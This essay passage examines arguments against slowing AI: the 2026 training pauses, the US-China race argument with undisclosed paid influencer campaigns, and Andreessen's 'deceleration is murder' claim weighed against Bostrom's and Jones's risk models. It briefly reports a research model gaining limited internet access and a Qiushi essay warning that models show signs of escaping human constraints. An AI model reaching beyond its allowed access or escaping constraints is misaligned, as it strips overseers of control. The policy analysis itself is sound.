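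Nobody appears to have published an equivalent experiment about AI, though one would be easy to run. Researchers could tell one group that much more powerful AI is certain to arrive, tell another that it is likely, and tell a third nothing about its chances. They could then ask everyone whether they support a pause and invite them to write to their representative. If people respond to AI as they do to speed limits, those who hear "certainly" might accept it, while those who hear "probably" might oppose it more strongly. In that case, an honest forecaster who says "probably" wouldn't weaken opposition. But this is a loose guess, because a speed limit restricts something drivers already do, and most people don't experience AI development as a restriction.

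### The pauses of 2026

By the end of 2026, AI companies had themselves provided some evidence that AI development can be paused. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was pausing some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 30 November, Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company wanted to address safety and security concerns. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026,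 *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

So a leading company can stop training when its managers decide to. That disproves the crudest version of the inevitability claim, that AI advances outside human control. The more serious version is that nobody could stop the whole industry for years. These pauses don't disprove that, because they lasted only weeks and each company chose its own.

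They may not have slowed AI much either. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One likely reason the effect is so small is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay. The group's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), called the announcement a step in the right direction but not far enough.

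Other kinds of restraint might gain more time. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested both ideas in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, where a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. They considered these delays small compared with the extra year or two whose benefits Amodei had written about. They explain that the waits gain so little because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

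These numbers suggest that small voluntary measures have small effects, which is no surprise. They don't show what large compulsory measures would do, so they don't prove that AI is unstoppable. The estimates also depend on one group's model, and a date for dangerous capabilities isn't the same as a date for superintelligence. But they make it hard to think of stopping AI as a single act that either works or fails, because in this model a two-week wait before using each new system gains more than a month, while one six-week delay in training gains a few days.

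Amodei announced the training delay in an essay that calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". As Lifland quotes him, he gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. The last two are reasons not to want a pause. Only the first is relevant to whether a pause is feasible, because authoritarian states might refuse to join it. A reader who accepts that a pause is infeasible may never ask whether it is undesirable. Still, Amodei gave his reasons publicly, so others could answer them, and he said that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that people could build AI safely.

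Lifland treats the obstacles to slowing AI as problems to plan for. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research, but only as fast as America needed to avoid losing.

### Fatalistic warnings

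People who warn about AI, not only those who want less regulation, can talk as if its development were unstoppable. Blumenthal called it "inexorable" in a speech about pandemic viruses and human extinction.

Oldenburg and Papyshev call MIRI's text "explicitly fatalistic" because it presents disaster as virtually certain unless governments act drastically and soon. The label doesn't quite fit, since MIRI's argument depends on human choices making a difference. MIRI wants a global "off switch" for the development of superintelligence and thinks there is still a narrow window in which to create one.

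Yet Oldenburg and Papyshev are right to worry about offering people only two futures. A reader who hears that the choice is between a worldwide halt and extinction, and who thinks a halt very unlikely, may decide that nothing is worth doing and ignore smaller measures that might lower the risk, such as the licences and safety brakes that Blumenthal discussed. An investor who says that nobody can stop AI encourages the same bad inference, though through calm rather than despair. Someone who warns that AI will kill everyone and that nobody can prevent it has even less excuse for encouraging it, since he thinks far more is at stake.

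## The claim that China will win if America slows down

Amodei argues that a pause is infeasible, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. This is a form of the race argument, that if one country or company holds back, it only hands the lead to a rival. In America, the rival named is nearly always China. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Palantir, which sells data software to armed forces and governments, has used a similar argument for building AI weapons. Its manifesto, as quoted by Fortune (2026), warns that America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates".

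OpenAI and Palantir made the argument under their own names. In spring 2026, lifestyle influencers also spread a related message without telling their followers who was paying them.

### $5,000 a video

Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers and politics, learned about the campaign when a marketing agency invited her to join it. She wrote about it in WIRED in May. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) reprints long passages from her report. The group is a fierce critic of big technology companies, but the passages are Lorenz's own.

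The agency, SM4, was working for a nonprofit called Build American AI. Lorenz found that creators were getting offers such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's AI progress as a threat. An SM4 employee told her that the client wanted "a push to mention China and America and why beating China is so important". Several other creators confirmed the details.

The campaign had two phases, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which summarises Lorenz's report. In the first, influencers praised American AI in ordinary posts about family life or getting organised. One mother told her 412,000 Instagram followers that investing in American AI would help the country lead in innovation and create jobs. In the second, the agency asked for explicit warnings about China, which creators could deliver while cooking or looking after their children.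 Some creators refused because they disliked the focus on China or didn't want to make their posts political.

Build American AI supplied sample lines in which the speaker says she has "just learned" that China is trying very hard to beat America in AI. If China succeeds, she says, "it could mean that China gets personal data from me and my kids", and China could take jobs that belong in America. She ends by calling herself "Team USA".

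The campaign started with left-leaning women who post about lifestyle and family. It then sought left-leaning political commentators, business and technology figures, and men who post about lifestyle, according to a briefing document. The Trump administration already shared much of the group's position on regulation, so the group presumably most needed to persuade people on the left.

Lorenz describes two posts from the first phase whose creators labelled them as ads but didn't name the advertiser. The creators' followers could tell that somebody had paid for the posts, but not that the money came from a group with a stake in AI regulation.

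### Who paid

Build American AI is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). Leading the Future started in August 2025 with $100 million in backing. It promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", according to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have given it $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna have given $25 million together.

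Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors, as Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) explained when the group launched. Election records show the group had received $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of 2025. By August 2026 it had about $50 million in cash, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*.

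OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate affiliation with either group and had "not provided funding or any other support to them", as quoted in Garrison Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete. OpenAI also wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had never donated to a super PAC and that Brockman had acted in a personal capacity. Brockman had said a few days earlier that the money was his and his wife's, Gizmodo reported.

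Nathan Leamer, the director of Build American AI, gave a different account. In May he texted a reporter that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say", according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

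All of the denials could be literally true. The Brockmans gave money to Leading the Future, which funds Build American AI, and Leamer may have been treating the Brockmans' money as OpenAI's. But Leamer runs the nonprofit, and his messages show how he understood the arrangement. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, also advised on setting up both groups, though he says he is no longer involved.

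The link to Palantir is weaker. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the company, has supported Leading the Future. Josh Vlasto, one of the super PAC's two leaders, told City & State (2026) that Lonsdale had given to an affiliated Republican committee. That doesn't show that Palantir paid for the videos, so this evidence doesn't fully support The Tech Oversight Project's headline.

It hardly matters to someone watching a video whether OpenAI or its president gave the money, because either way at least some of it came from people who stand to gain if the government regulates AI lightly.

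Build American AI also ran advertisements that asked people to help "beat China" by giving the group their contact details. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on these advertisements by early March and had signed up at least 500,000 people, whom it called grassroots supporters. Some of the advertisements said that "Congress must act now", which sounds like a call for regulation, but the group's template letter to legislators asked them to "clear away unnecessary regulations". Some people may therefore have joined a campaign whose aims they opposed.

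### Using one fear to lower another

The influencer script appeals to fears about children's data and jobs, but it can also reassure people about AI. A mother who was worried about what chatbots might do to her children hears that the real danger is a Chinese chatbot. The American companies she was worried about now seem to be on her side, and limiting them starts to look like helping the enemy.

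The sample lines don't mention regulation, so they leave that last step to the viewer or a later message. Leading the Future made the connection explicit when it promised to fight policies that would help China. On Noggle's trickery account, it can be manipulative to direct people's attention to a smaller danger and away from a larger one, even if both are real. Whether the campaign did this depends on which danger the people behind it thought was larger, and nobody has published evidence of what they thought.

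People can also use China as a reason to ignore opponents. In May 2026 the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, said that some of the local opposition to data centres was "foreign-sourced dark money". An investor on the podcast *All-In* suspected that the Chinese Communist Party was funding a campaign. *The theory taking the rich by storm* (Brumfiel, 2026) found little direct evidence for this theory. The message is dismissive because a resident who complains about her electricity bill doesn't get an answer if people treat her as a foreign agent.

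China does try to influence the debate. In June OpenAI said it had banned accounts, probably run by a Chinese firm with government clients, that had used ChatGPT to write posts against data centres. But OpenAI also said such operations latch onto existing local issues and "sincerely held beliefs". Evidence that China amplified opposition to data centres therefore doesn't show that China created it.

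### The race argument, step by step

The influencer script is a poor guide to whether the race argument is any good. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. China is close behind America in AI.
2. The proposed limits would slow America enough to lose its lead.
3. China wouldn't slow down too.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the harm the limits would prevent.

The conclusion is that America should reject the limits. All four premises have to be true, but people who make the argument in public often defend only the claim that China is close.

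#### How close China is

That claim is largely true. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The best models that anyone can download are now Chinese. American intelligence agencies called China the "most capable strategic competitor" in AI in their 2026 threat assessment, as quoted in People's Daily's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026).

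Comparisons of released models leave out whatever American and Chinese companies are keeping private. They are also weak evidence of what would happen if America slowed down, because some of China's progress comes from learning from American models. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies that partly copy them would probably slow down somewhat too.

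#### Whether the rules would cost America its lead

This depends on the rule. Complying with California's SB 53 takes staff time but doesn't stop anyone from training a model, so it seems very unlikely to cause a seven-month delay. Even the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were planned to last only days or weeks.

Leading the Future's record also counts against the premise. In 2025 it warned against a "patchwork" of state laws, and it later spent millions opposing Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. Transformer reported that by summer 2026 Leading the Future had endorsed that act and Build American AI had endorsed a similar bill in Illinois. Build American AI still objected to the Illinois bill's outside audits, but in the statement Gizmodo quotes, it complained that audits might become politicised or ineffective. The groups may have changed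 their minds for tactical reasons, since a mild law can prevent a stricter one. But they would hardly have endorsed these measures if they thought the measures would let China win.

The premise is much more plausible for stricter proposals. In December 2026 Transformer described a draft federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. A limit strict enough to reduce the danger much could delay American AI development by months or years, and America might well lose its lead if China didn't slow down too. The race argument is therefore a serious objection to a long pause by America alone, but a weak objection to making companies publish their test results.

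#### Whether China would slow down

Nobody knows whether China would win if America slowed down, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Chinese officials have begun to talk about AI risk in much stronger terms. In November an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. That month China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system.

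Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put it in a written statement. After an earlier summit, in September, Washington had announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

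None of this commits China to building AI more slowly. A country that is behind also has good reason to praise caution, because a slowdown would help it catch up. Still, it is no longer reasonable to say that China's leaders ignore the danger or won't discuss it. Someone who says China will never agree to limits needs to explain why the talks can't produce any. An American government would find it hard to test that claim if it had already ruled out limits of its own.

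Chinese state media make the opposite complaint, that Americans exaggerate the threat. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, used Lorenz's report as evidence of "threat inflation" that serves American industry. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so. It was right about the influencers, but it presented their campaign as an extension of an official American effort, whereas Lorenz's evidence concerns a private group.

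#### Whether a Chinese lead would be worse

People often talk about winning the AI race without saying what the winner would get. If China would only have the best chatbot for a few months, American companies would lose money and prestige, but countries can tolerate that. A few months might matter more than anything else in politics if the first country to build superhuman AI could dominate all the others. The race argument can justify accepting a serious risk of catastrophe only if winning would bring something close to that kind of dominance.

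That picture also makes AI itself look more dangerous. A system powerful enough to give one country control of the world would be a disaster if its makers couldn't control it, whichever country they lived in.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that slowing down would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 to 7 per cent, but raise the chance of China taking the lead by 20 percentage points. Slowing down would then be worth it if a Chinese lead were less than 15 per cent as bad as the catastrophe, because 3 divided by 20 is 0.15. Someone who thinks catastrophe means extinction will probably find it easy to conclude that slowing down is worth it, while someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a thousand will not.

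The calculation also assumes that an American slowdown would make the world safer. The most troubling objection to America stopping alone is that a less careful Chinese laboratory might build the same dangerous system a little later, in which case the chance of catastrophe might not fall at all.

### Racing in order to be careful

Some people who fear catastrophe use the race argument for this reason. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that America needed a comfortable lead so that it could slow down at the most dangerous moment. A country two years ahead can spend six months checking that a system is safe, but it may feel that it can't spend even a week if its lead is only two months. Lifland's plan relies less on racing, but his pause would also end if China kept going.

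In this version, the lead is time that America can use to work on safety. That answers the mother in the script, who might reasonably ask what beating China is for. This version also supports policies that slow China down without speeding America up, such as stopping the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies. And it gives America a reason to negotiate, because a country is in a better position to ask for an agreement while it is ahead.

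The weakness is that the right moment to slow down may never seem to arrive. Each new system brings money and military uses, and a government that has spent years telling people that second place would be a disaster will struggle to explain why it is slowing down. This is a reason to doubt that leaders would keep their word, but it doesn't show that people like Aschenbrenner are using China as an excuse.

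### Nvidia and the sale of chips to China

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, was perhaps the speaker with the most direct interest in this. *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he left holding about 3.6 per cent of the company. That stake is worth more than $100 billion at Nvidia's recent market value.

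In November 2025 Huang told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race", pointing to China's cheaper energy and lighter regulation. He complained that American states might produce fifty different sets of rules. After the remark made headlines, Nvidia released a softer statement from him, saying that China was "nanoseconds behind America" and that it was vital for America to win. China could be slightly behind now and still win later, so the two statements are compatible, but the change of emphasis was convenient for Huang, who needed the American government's goodwill.

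Huang also wanted to sell chips to China. In May 2025, he had called American export controls a failure, arguing that they had greatly reduced Nvidia's share of the Chinese market and encouraged Chinese companies to make their own chips. He said the world's AI would keep running on American technology if Chinese developers kept using Nvidia's products.

This is a serious argument, and people with no Nvidia shares have made it. But it fits awkwardly with the claim that a Chinese lead would be a disaster, since chips are one of the things China most lacks and selling it better ones could help it take the lead. Huang could answer that China's dependence on American chips is worth more to America than a temporary shortage in China. To judge that, we would need to know how quickly Chinese firms can make good chips themselves, and his shareholding isn't evidence about that.

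Amodei takes the opposite side on chips, and he has an interest too. Anthropic buys chips and competes with Chinese developers, so it benefits if those developers can't get them. Both men would profit from their own advice, so we can't tell from their interests which of them is right. Those interests are a reason to look for evidence from people who don't gain either way, and to check whether a speaker applies the argument only where it helps him. Huang used the race with China to argue both against state regulation and for selling to China. Both positions serve Nvidia's interests, which is suspicious, but he may have sincerely believed both.

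Other people have promoted Nvidia's position less openly. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found in November 2026 that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to share articles, most of which favoured the AI industry. The publication belongs to the Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies. It traced the links to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that declined to comment. One article was titled "Trump's latest move to ensure American AI dominance", referring to the sale of Nvidia chips to China. Most posts didn't disclose any payment. One disclosure named Build American AI, but the investigation doesn't show who paid for the posts about Nvidia.

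Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* described a network of more than 400 apparently fake accounts that had taken Nvidia's side on chip exports for a year. When Senator Chris Van Hollen criticised chip sales to China, one account called his post "fear bait". Nvidia said that it had recently learned of the accounts and was trying to find out who was behind them. Nobody has shown that Nvidia or Huang paid for the accounts, and the company could have benefited from them without being involved.

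### Whether the argument persuades voters

The best available poll suggests that most Americans don't accept the race argument's case for fewer rules and faster development. In spring 2025 Gallup asked just over 3,000 adults to choose between two priorities for the government. Eighty per cent preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The Special Competitive Studies Project sponsored the poll. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, founded this think tank to help America compete with China, so it had little reason to want this answer.

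But the question didn't mention China, and many people might answer differently if it did. It was also about "rules" in general, which people can support in a survey without giving anything up. To test the message properly, researchers would show it to one group, show another group a message of the same length about something else, and then ask both about a particular law. Build American AI may have run such tests privately, as campaigns often do, but it hasn't published any.

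The 2026 midterm elections are an imperfect substitute. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reported that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with results by the next morning. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most Republicans whom the AI groups supported had lost. Public First, a rival network that wants tighter regulation and whose donors include Amodei, called the outcome "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

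We can learn very little about the China message from these results. White's count combines AI money with cryptocurrency money, and people vote for candidates for many reasons. The AI groups had also mostly stayed out of close races. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. They had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had probably noticed how unpopular AI had become. If so, the groups doubted that any message, including the one about China, would save a candidate whom voters associated with the industry.

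### The argument and the campaign under the five questions

The race argument does much better on the five questions than the influencer campaign does, so it would be a mistake to judge either one by the other.

| Question | The race argument | The influencer campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Is it false or misleading? | China is close, but the claim that modest rules would lose the lead has little support | The script misleads about what a Chinese lead would mean for a family |
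| Does the speaker believe it or care? | Many plainly do, including people who fear catastrophe | Creators read a scripted discovery; what the funders believe is unknown |
| Does the audience know who speaks and pays? | Usually | Some posts had an advertising label but no sponsor's name |
| Reasons or pressure? | Mostly reasons, with some false urgency | Mostly patriotism and worry about children |
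| Does the emotion fit the evidence? | Concern about China does; calm about AI doesn't follow from it | The fear is poorly matched to the danger |

The script's line about children's data is the clearest example of a misleading claim. A Chinese company can collect an American child's data if the child uses its app, whether or not China has the best AI. An American company can collect the data too. Similarly, AI could take the jobs the speaker is worried about even if American companies built every model.

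The phrase "I just learned" is worse, because it presents an advertiser's message as something a friend has found out for herself. It would fail Breakey's sunlight test, since few followers would be as moved if they knew an agency had written the discovery and offered $5,000 for it.

Build American AI could fairly defend its appeal to fear by saying that political advertising is always emotional, that the danger from China is real, and that groups warning about AI also pay creators. That defense doesn't explain why the sponsor's name was missing. OpenAI said in its June statement that groups campaigning on AI should "be honest about whom they represent". Build American AI could have met that standard by having each creator name it in the video. It could also have helped viewers judge the argument by telling them which proposed law would let China win.

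## The claim that slowing AI down costs lives

Amodei also opposes a pause partly because of AI's benefits, the greatest of which might be cures for disease. If AI would cure the sick, slowing it down means that some of them will die waiting. Marc Andreessen, whose firm told two governments that researchers had solved AI's black box problem, has made this argument in the harshest terms.

### "A form of murder"

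In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that AI could prevent many common causes of death, "from car crashes to pandemics to wartime friendly fire". He added that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths "preventable by the AI that was prevented from existing" are "a form of murder".

AI is only one of the essay's subjects. Andreessen argues that everything good comes from economic growth, that technology is the only lasting source of growth, and that free markets are the best way to get it. He endorses accelerationism by name. Most of the text consists of short declarations beginning "We believe", and the tone is somewhere between a sermon and a call to arms. It opens with "We are being lied to", and Andreessen soon says he is "here to bring the good news". He calls humans "the apex predator" and writes that "the lightning works for us".

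He also lists enemies, which he says are bad ideas rather than bad people. He believes a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology has gone on for sixty years under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". The list also includes socialism, bureaucracy, monopolies and the "know-it-all credentialed expert worldview". He describes people who hold these ideas as "captured" and suffering from bitterness and rage, and promises to explain to them that "their fears are unwarranted".

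404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"* treated Andreessen's line about murder as covering any obstacle to AI. He didn't mention regulation in that passage, and the charge wouldn't apply to a rule that didn't slow AI down. But most rules strict enough to reduce a catastrophic risk would slow AI at least a little, so the headline was fair.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

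The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a much more careful version of the argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), starting from the fact that about 170,000 people die every day. Some critics compare building superhuman AI to Russian roulette, but Bostrom thinks it is more like risky surgery for a fatal heart condition, because a patient who refuses the operation isn't safe either. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superhuman AI, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

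The claim depends on whether AI would cure disease. If it would, each year of delay causes deaths, and the delay is worthwhile only if it prevents more deaths than it causes.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that advanced AI would prevent 20 million deaths a year, about a third of the world's total, and that a pause would delay this by one year. Suppose also that safety researchers would use the year to cut the chance of human extinction from 10 to 9 per cent. The delay would result in 20 million deaths that AI would have prevented. But one per cent of eight billion people is 80 million, so the lower risk of extinction would save 80 million lives on average, 60 million more than would be lost through the delay.

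| Deaths AI would prevent each year | Length of delay | Cut in extinction risk | Average result of delaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 1 year | 1 point | 60 million lives saved |
| 62 million (every death) | 1 year | 1 point | 18 million lives saved |
| 20 million | 3 years | 1 point | 20 million lives saved |
| 20 million | 1 year | 0.1 points | 12 million lives lost |

Whether slowing AI down saves lives on balance depends on how much it reduces the risk of extinction. Even if AI prevented every death, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut that risk by about 0.8 percentage points. If AI prevented 20 million deaths a year, a cut of 0.25 points would be enough.

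People's views of extinction risk vary by much more than that. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that "we all die" at about 50 per cent. If he is right, a year's delay that removed a fiftieth of the danger would cut the risk by one percentage point. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't justify the delay on these numbers, because that is less than the quarter of a point the delay would have to remove. Even if the danger is large, the delay would lose lives and save none if researchers learned nothing during the pause or a less careful developer caught up.

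The example also counts a child's death and a ninety-year-old's equally. If AI gave the 20 million people it saved ten more years each, a one-year delay would lose 200 million years of life. Extinction would take about 40 years from each of eight billion people, or 320 billion years in total, so the delay would be justified if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.06 percentage points. If AI could abolish ageing, however, the ninety-year-old would lose as much by dying early as the child, and the threshold would rise back to about 0.25 points.

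The example favours Andreessen by assuming that delaying more powerful AI by a year would also delay its cures by a year. Researchers could keep using existing or specialised AI to look for drugs during a pause. Bostrom accepts that less advanced AI could produce a breakthrough against ageing, and says it would then make sense to wait longer for superintelligence.

### How much risk the published models accept

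Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that AI medicine would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If AI medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

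He doesn't recommend taking a 97 per cent risk, because people can also wait while safety improves. In his simplest model of waiting, the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of extinction at the start, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence (1/40 and 1/1,400). If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a starting risk of 50 per cent justifies waiting about nine years and a risk of 20 per cent about eight months. At 10 per cent, the best choice in this model is to launch at once.

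That last result depends on Bostrom's simplifying assumption that the risk of death is the same at every age, which means 2.5 per cent of people die each year in his model. The real figure is about 0.8 per cent, or 170,000 deaths a day. When the risk of extinction is 10 per cent, a year of safety work lowers it by about one percentage point. This is less than the death rate in the model but more than the real one, so with the real rate it would be better to wait, at least at first.

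In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) showed that the risk of extinction worth accepting from AI depends heavily on whether AI lengthens lives. He considered an AI that raises economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year but carries a one-off risk of killing everyone. Under a common assumption about how quickly people value extra money less as they get richer, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent for the growth alone. If AI also halved the death rate, the limit would rise to 29 per cent. A fourth television adds little to a rich person's life, but extra years remain valuable, and Jones notes that they are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction.

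Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, counted economic growth but not longer lives. With growth of 30 per cent a year and slightly less risk aversion than in Jones's example, they found that a planner acting for everyone should accept a risk of only about 0.28 per cent. People on either side could therefore find a number to support their view, and much of the difference between the models' results comes from their assumptions about medicine.

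The models also differ on whose lives count. Bostrom considers only people alive today, though in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he said he wouldn't endorse this moral view all things considered. Jones treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. He acknowledges that many people feel otherwise, and one good reason is that extinction would also prevent future people from ever living. But in one version of his model with longer lives, giving future people more weight raises the acceptable risk above 90 per cent, because they would live longer too.

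Jones isn't an accelerationist. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he found that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk was justified in most of the scenarios he tried. Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, puts that at more than $310 billion a year for America alone.

#### Whether a pause would end

All these calculations change if a short pause could become permanent. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argued that investors would lose interest during a pause and that progress would be hard to restart. If the one-year pause in the example had a 10 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, the average number of lives lost would rise from 20 million to nearly 120 million, well above the 80 million the pause was expected to save. But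 a fifty-year pause would presumably make AI much safer than a one-year pause would, so the number of lives saved would rise too.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2026) thinks a very long halt is unlikely. She compares people who worry about one to a man on fire who doesn't want the fire put out in case he can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters say, people will probably want to go back to it. That seems right for a pause of a year or two, but is less clear for a global ban with an organisation to enforce it.

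### When a moral reason becomes a guilt trip

Making people feel guilty isn't always manipulative. Suppose a drug regulator leaves an application unopened for a year out of laziness, and patients die who could have had the drug. Someone who tells him so gives him a good reason to feel guilty. A second regulator spends the year checking whether the drug kills people. Patients die during that delay too, but he has done his job, even if the drug turns out to be safe. Andreessen's sentence about murder doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of delay.

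Murder normally means killing someone on purpose. People who want to slow AI down are usually trying to save lives. They may be badly wrong, and their mistake could lead to millions of deaths, but that wouldn't make them murderers.

A reader can accept the reasoning in Bostrom's version and still favour a delay because she thinks the risk is higher, the cures are further off or future generations matter more. Bostrom himself advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards very capable AI and then being ready to pause briefly before releasing it fully, when safety work would achieve the most. The claim that any deceleration is murder would also make murder of that pause and of the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

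A guilt trip is harder to argue with than an estimate. If someone says that a safety test will delay cures and cause 20 million deaths, a legislator can reply that the test should save 80 million people. If Andreessen calls the test murder because any deceleration is murder, no estimate can answer the accusation, and she has to defend her character before she can discuss the test. The word "murder" makes disagreeing more unpleasant without making her any more likely to be wrong. It pressures her whether or not Andreessen believes she deserves the guilt, but on Noggle's account he would be manipulating her only if he thought she didn't deserve it.

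Andreessen himself objects to guilt near the end of the manifesto, where he asks whether we want to build a world of "fear, guilt, and resentment" for our children. He also says his opponents are "not bad people", which is hard to reconcile with accusing them of a form of murder.

### Gambling with everyone's children

Coxon's charge that AI companies are gambling with people's lives has a more emotional version, that they are gambling with everyone's children.

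"Gambling" is a fairer word than "murder", because a gambler can hope to win and still put other people at risk. Amodei accepts a substantial chance that AI will destroy humanity, and his company builds it anyway. The public hasn't agreed to that risk. Growiec and Prettner think that a few political leaders and company heads will probably decide for everyone, and that these people's careers suggest they are unusually willing to take such risks. Binder (2021) thought in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who care about their own survival should be willing to take even bigger risks.

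Mentioning children puts pressure on parents, but it is also somewhat relevant, because children can't consent and have more years to lose. Bostrom's analysis implies that the young and healthy should want a longer delay than the old and sick. But a parent whose child has an incurable disease may want the developers to hurry. The charge leaves out how the gamble might help that child, just as Andreessen leaves out the catastrophe a delay might prevent.

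### The defence that it is a manifesto

A defender of Andreessen could say that nobody reads a manifesto for a balanced view. Andreessen signed the essay, published it on his firm's website and stated his aim in the title. He then answered the public's questions about it on a podcast, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*. The essay therefore does very well on disclosure, far better than the influencers' videos about China. Breakey's allowance for open advocates also helps Andreessen's case.

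He very likely means it. The manifesto serves his interests as an investor in AI, but he states the same beliefs about growth and markets far too often and at too great a length for them to be just a sales pitch. Someone convinced that AI poses no serious danger could sincerely believe that every delay causes deaths and prevents none.

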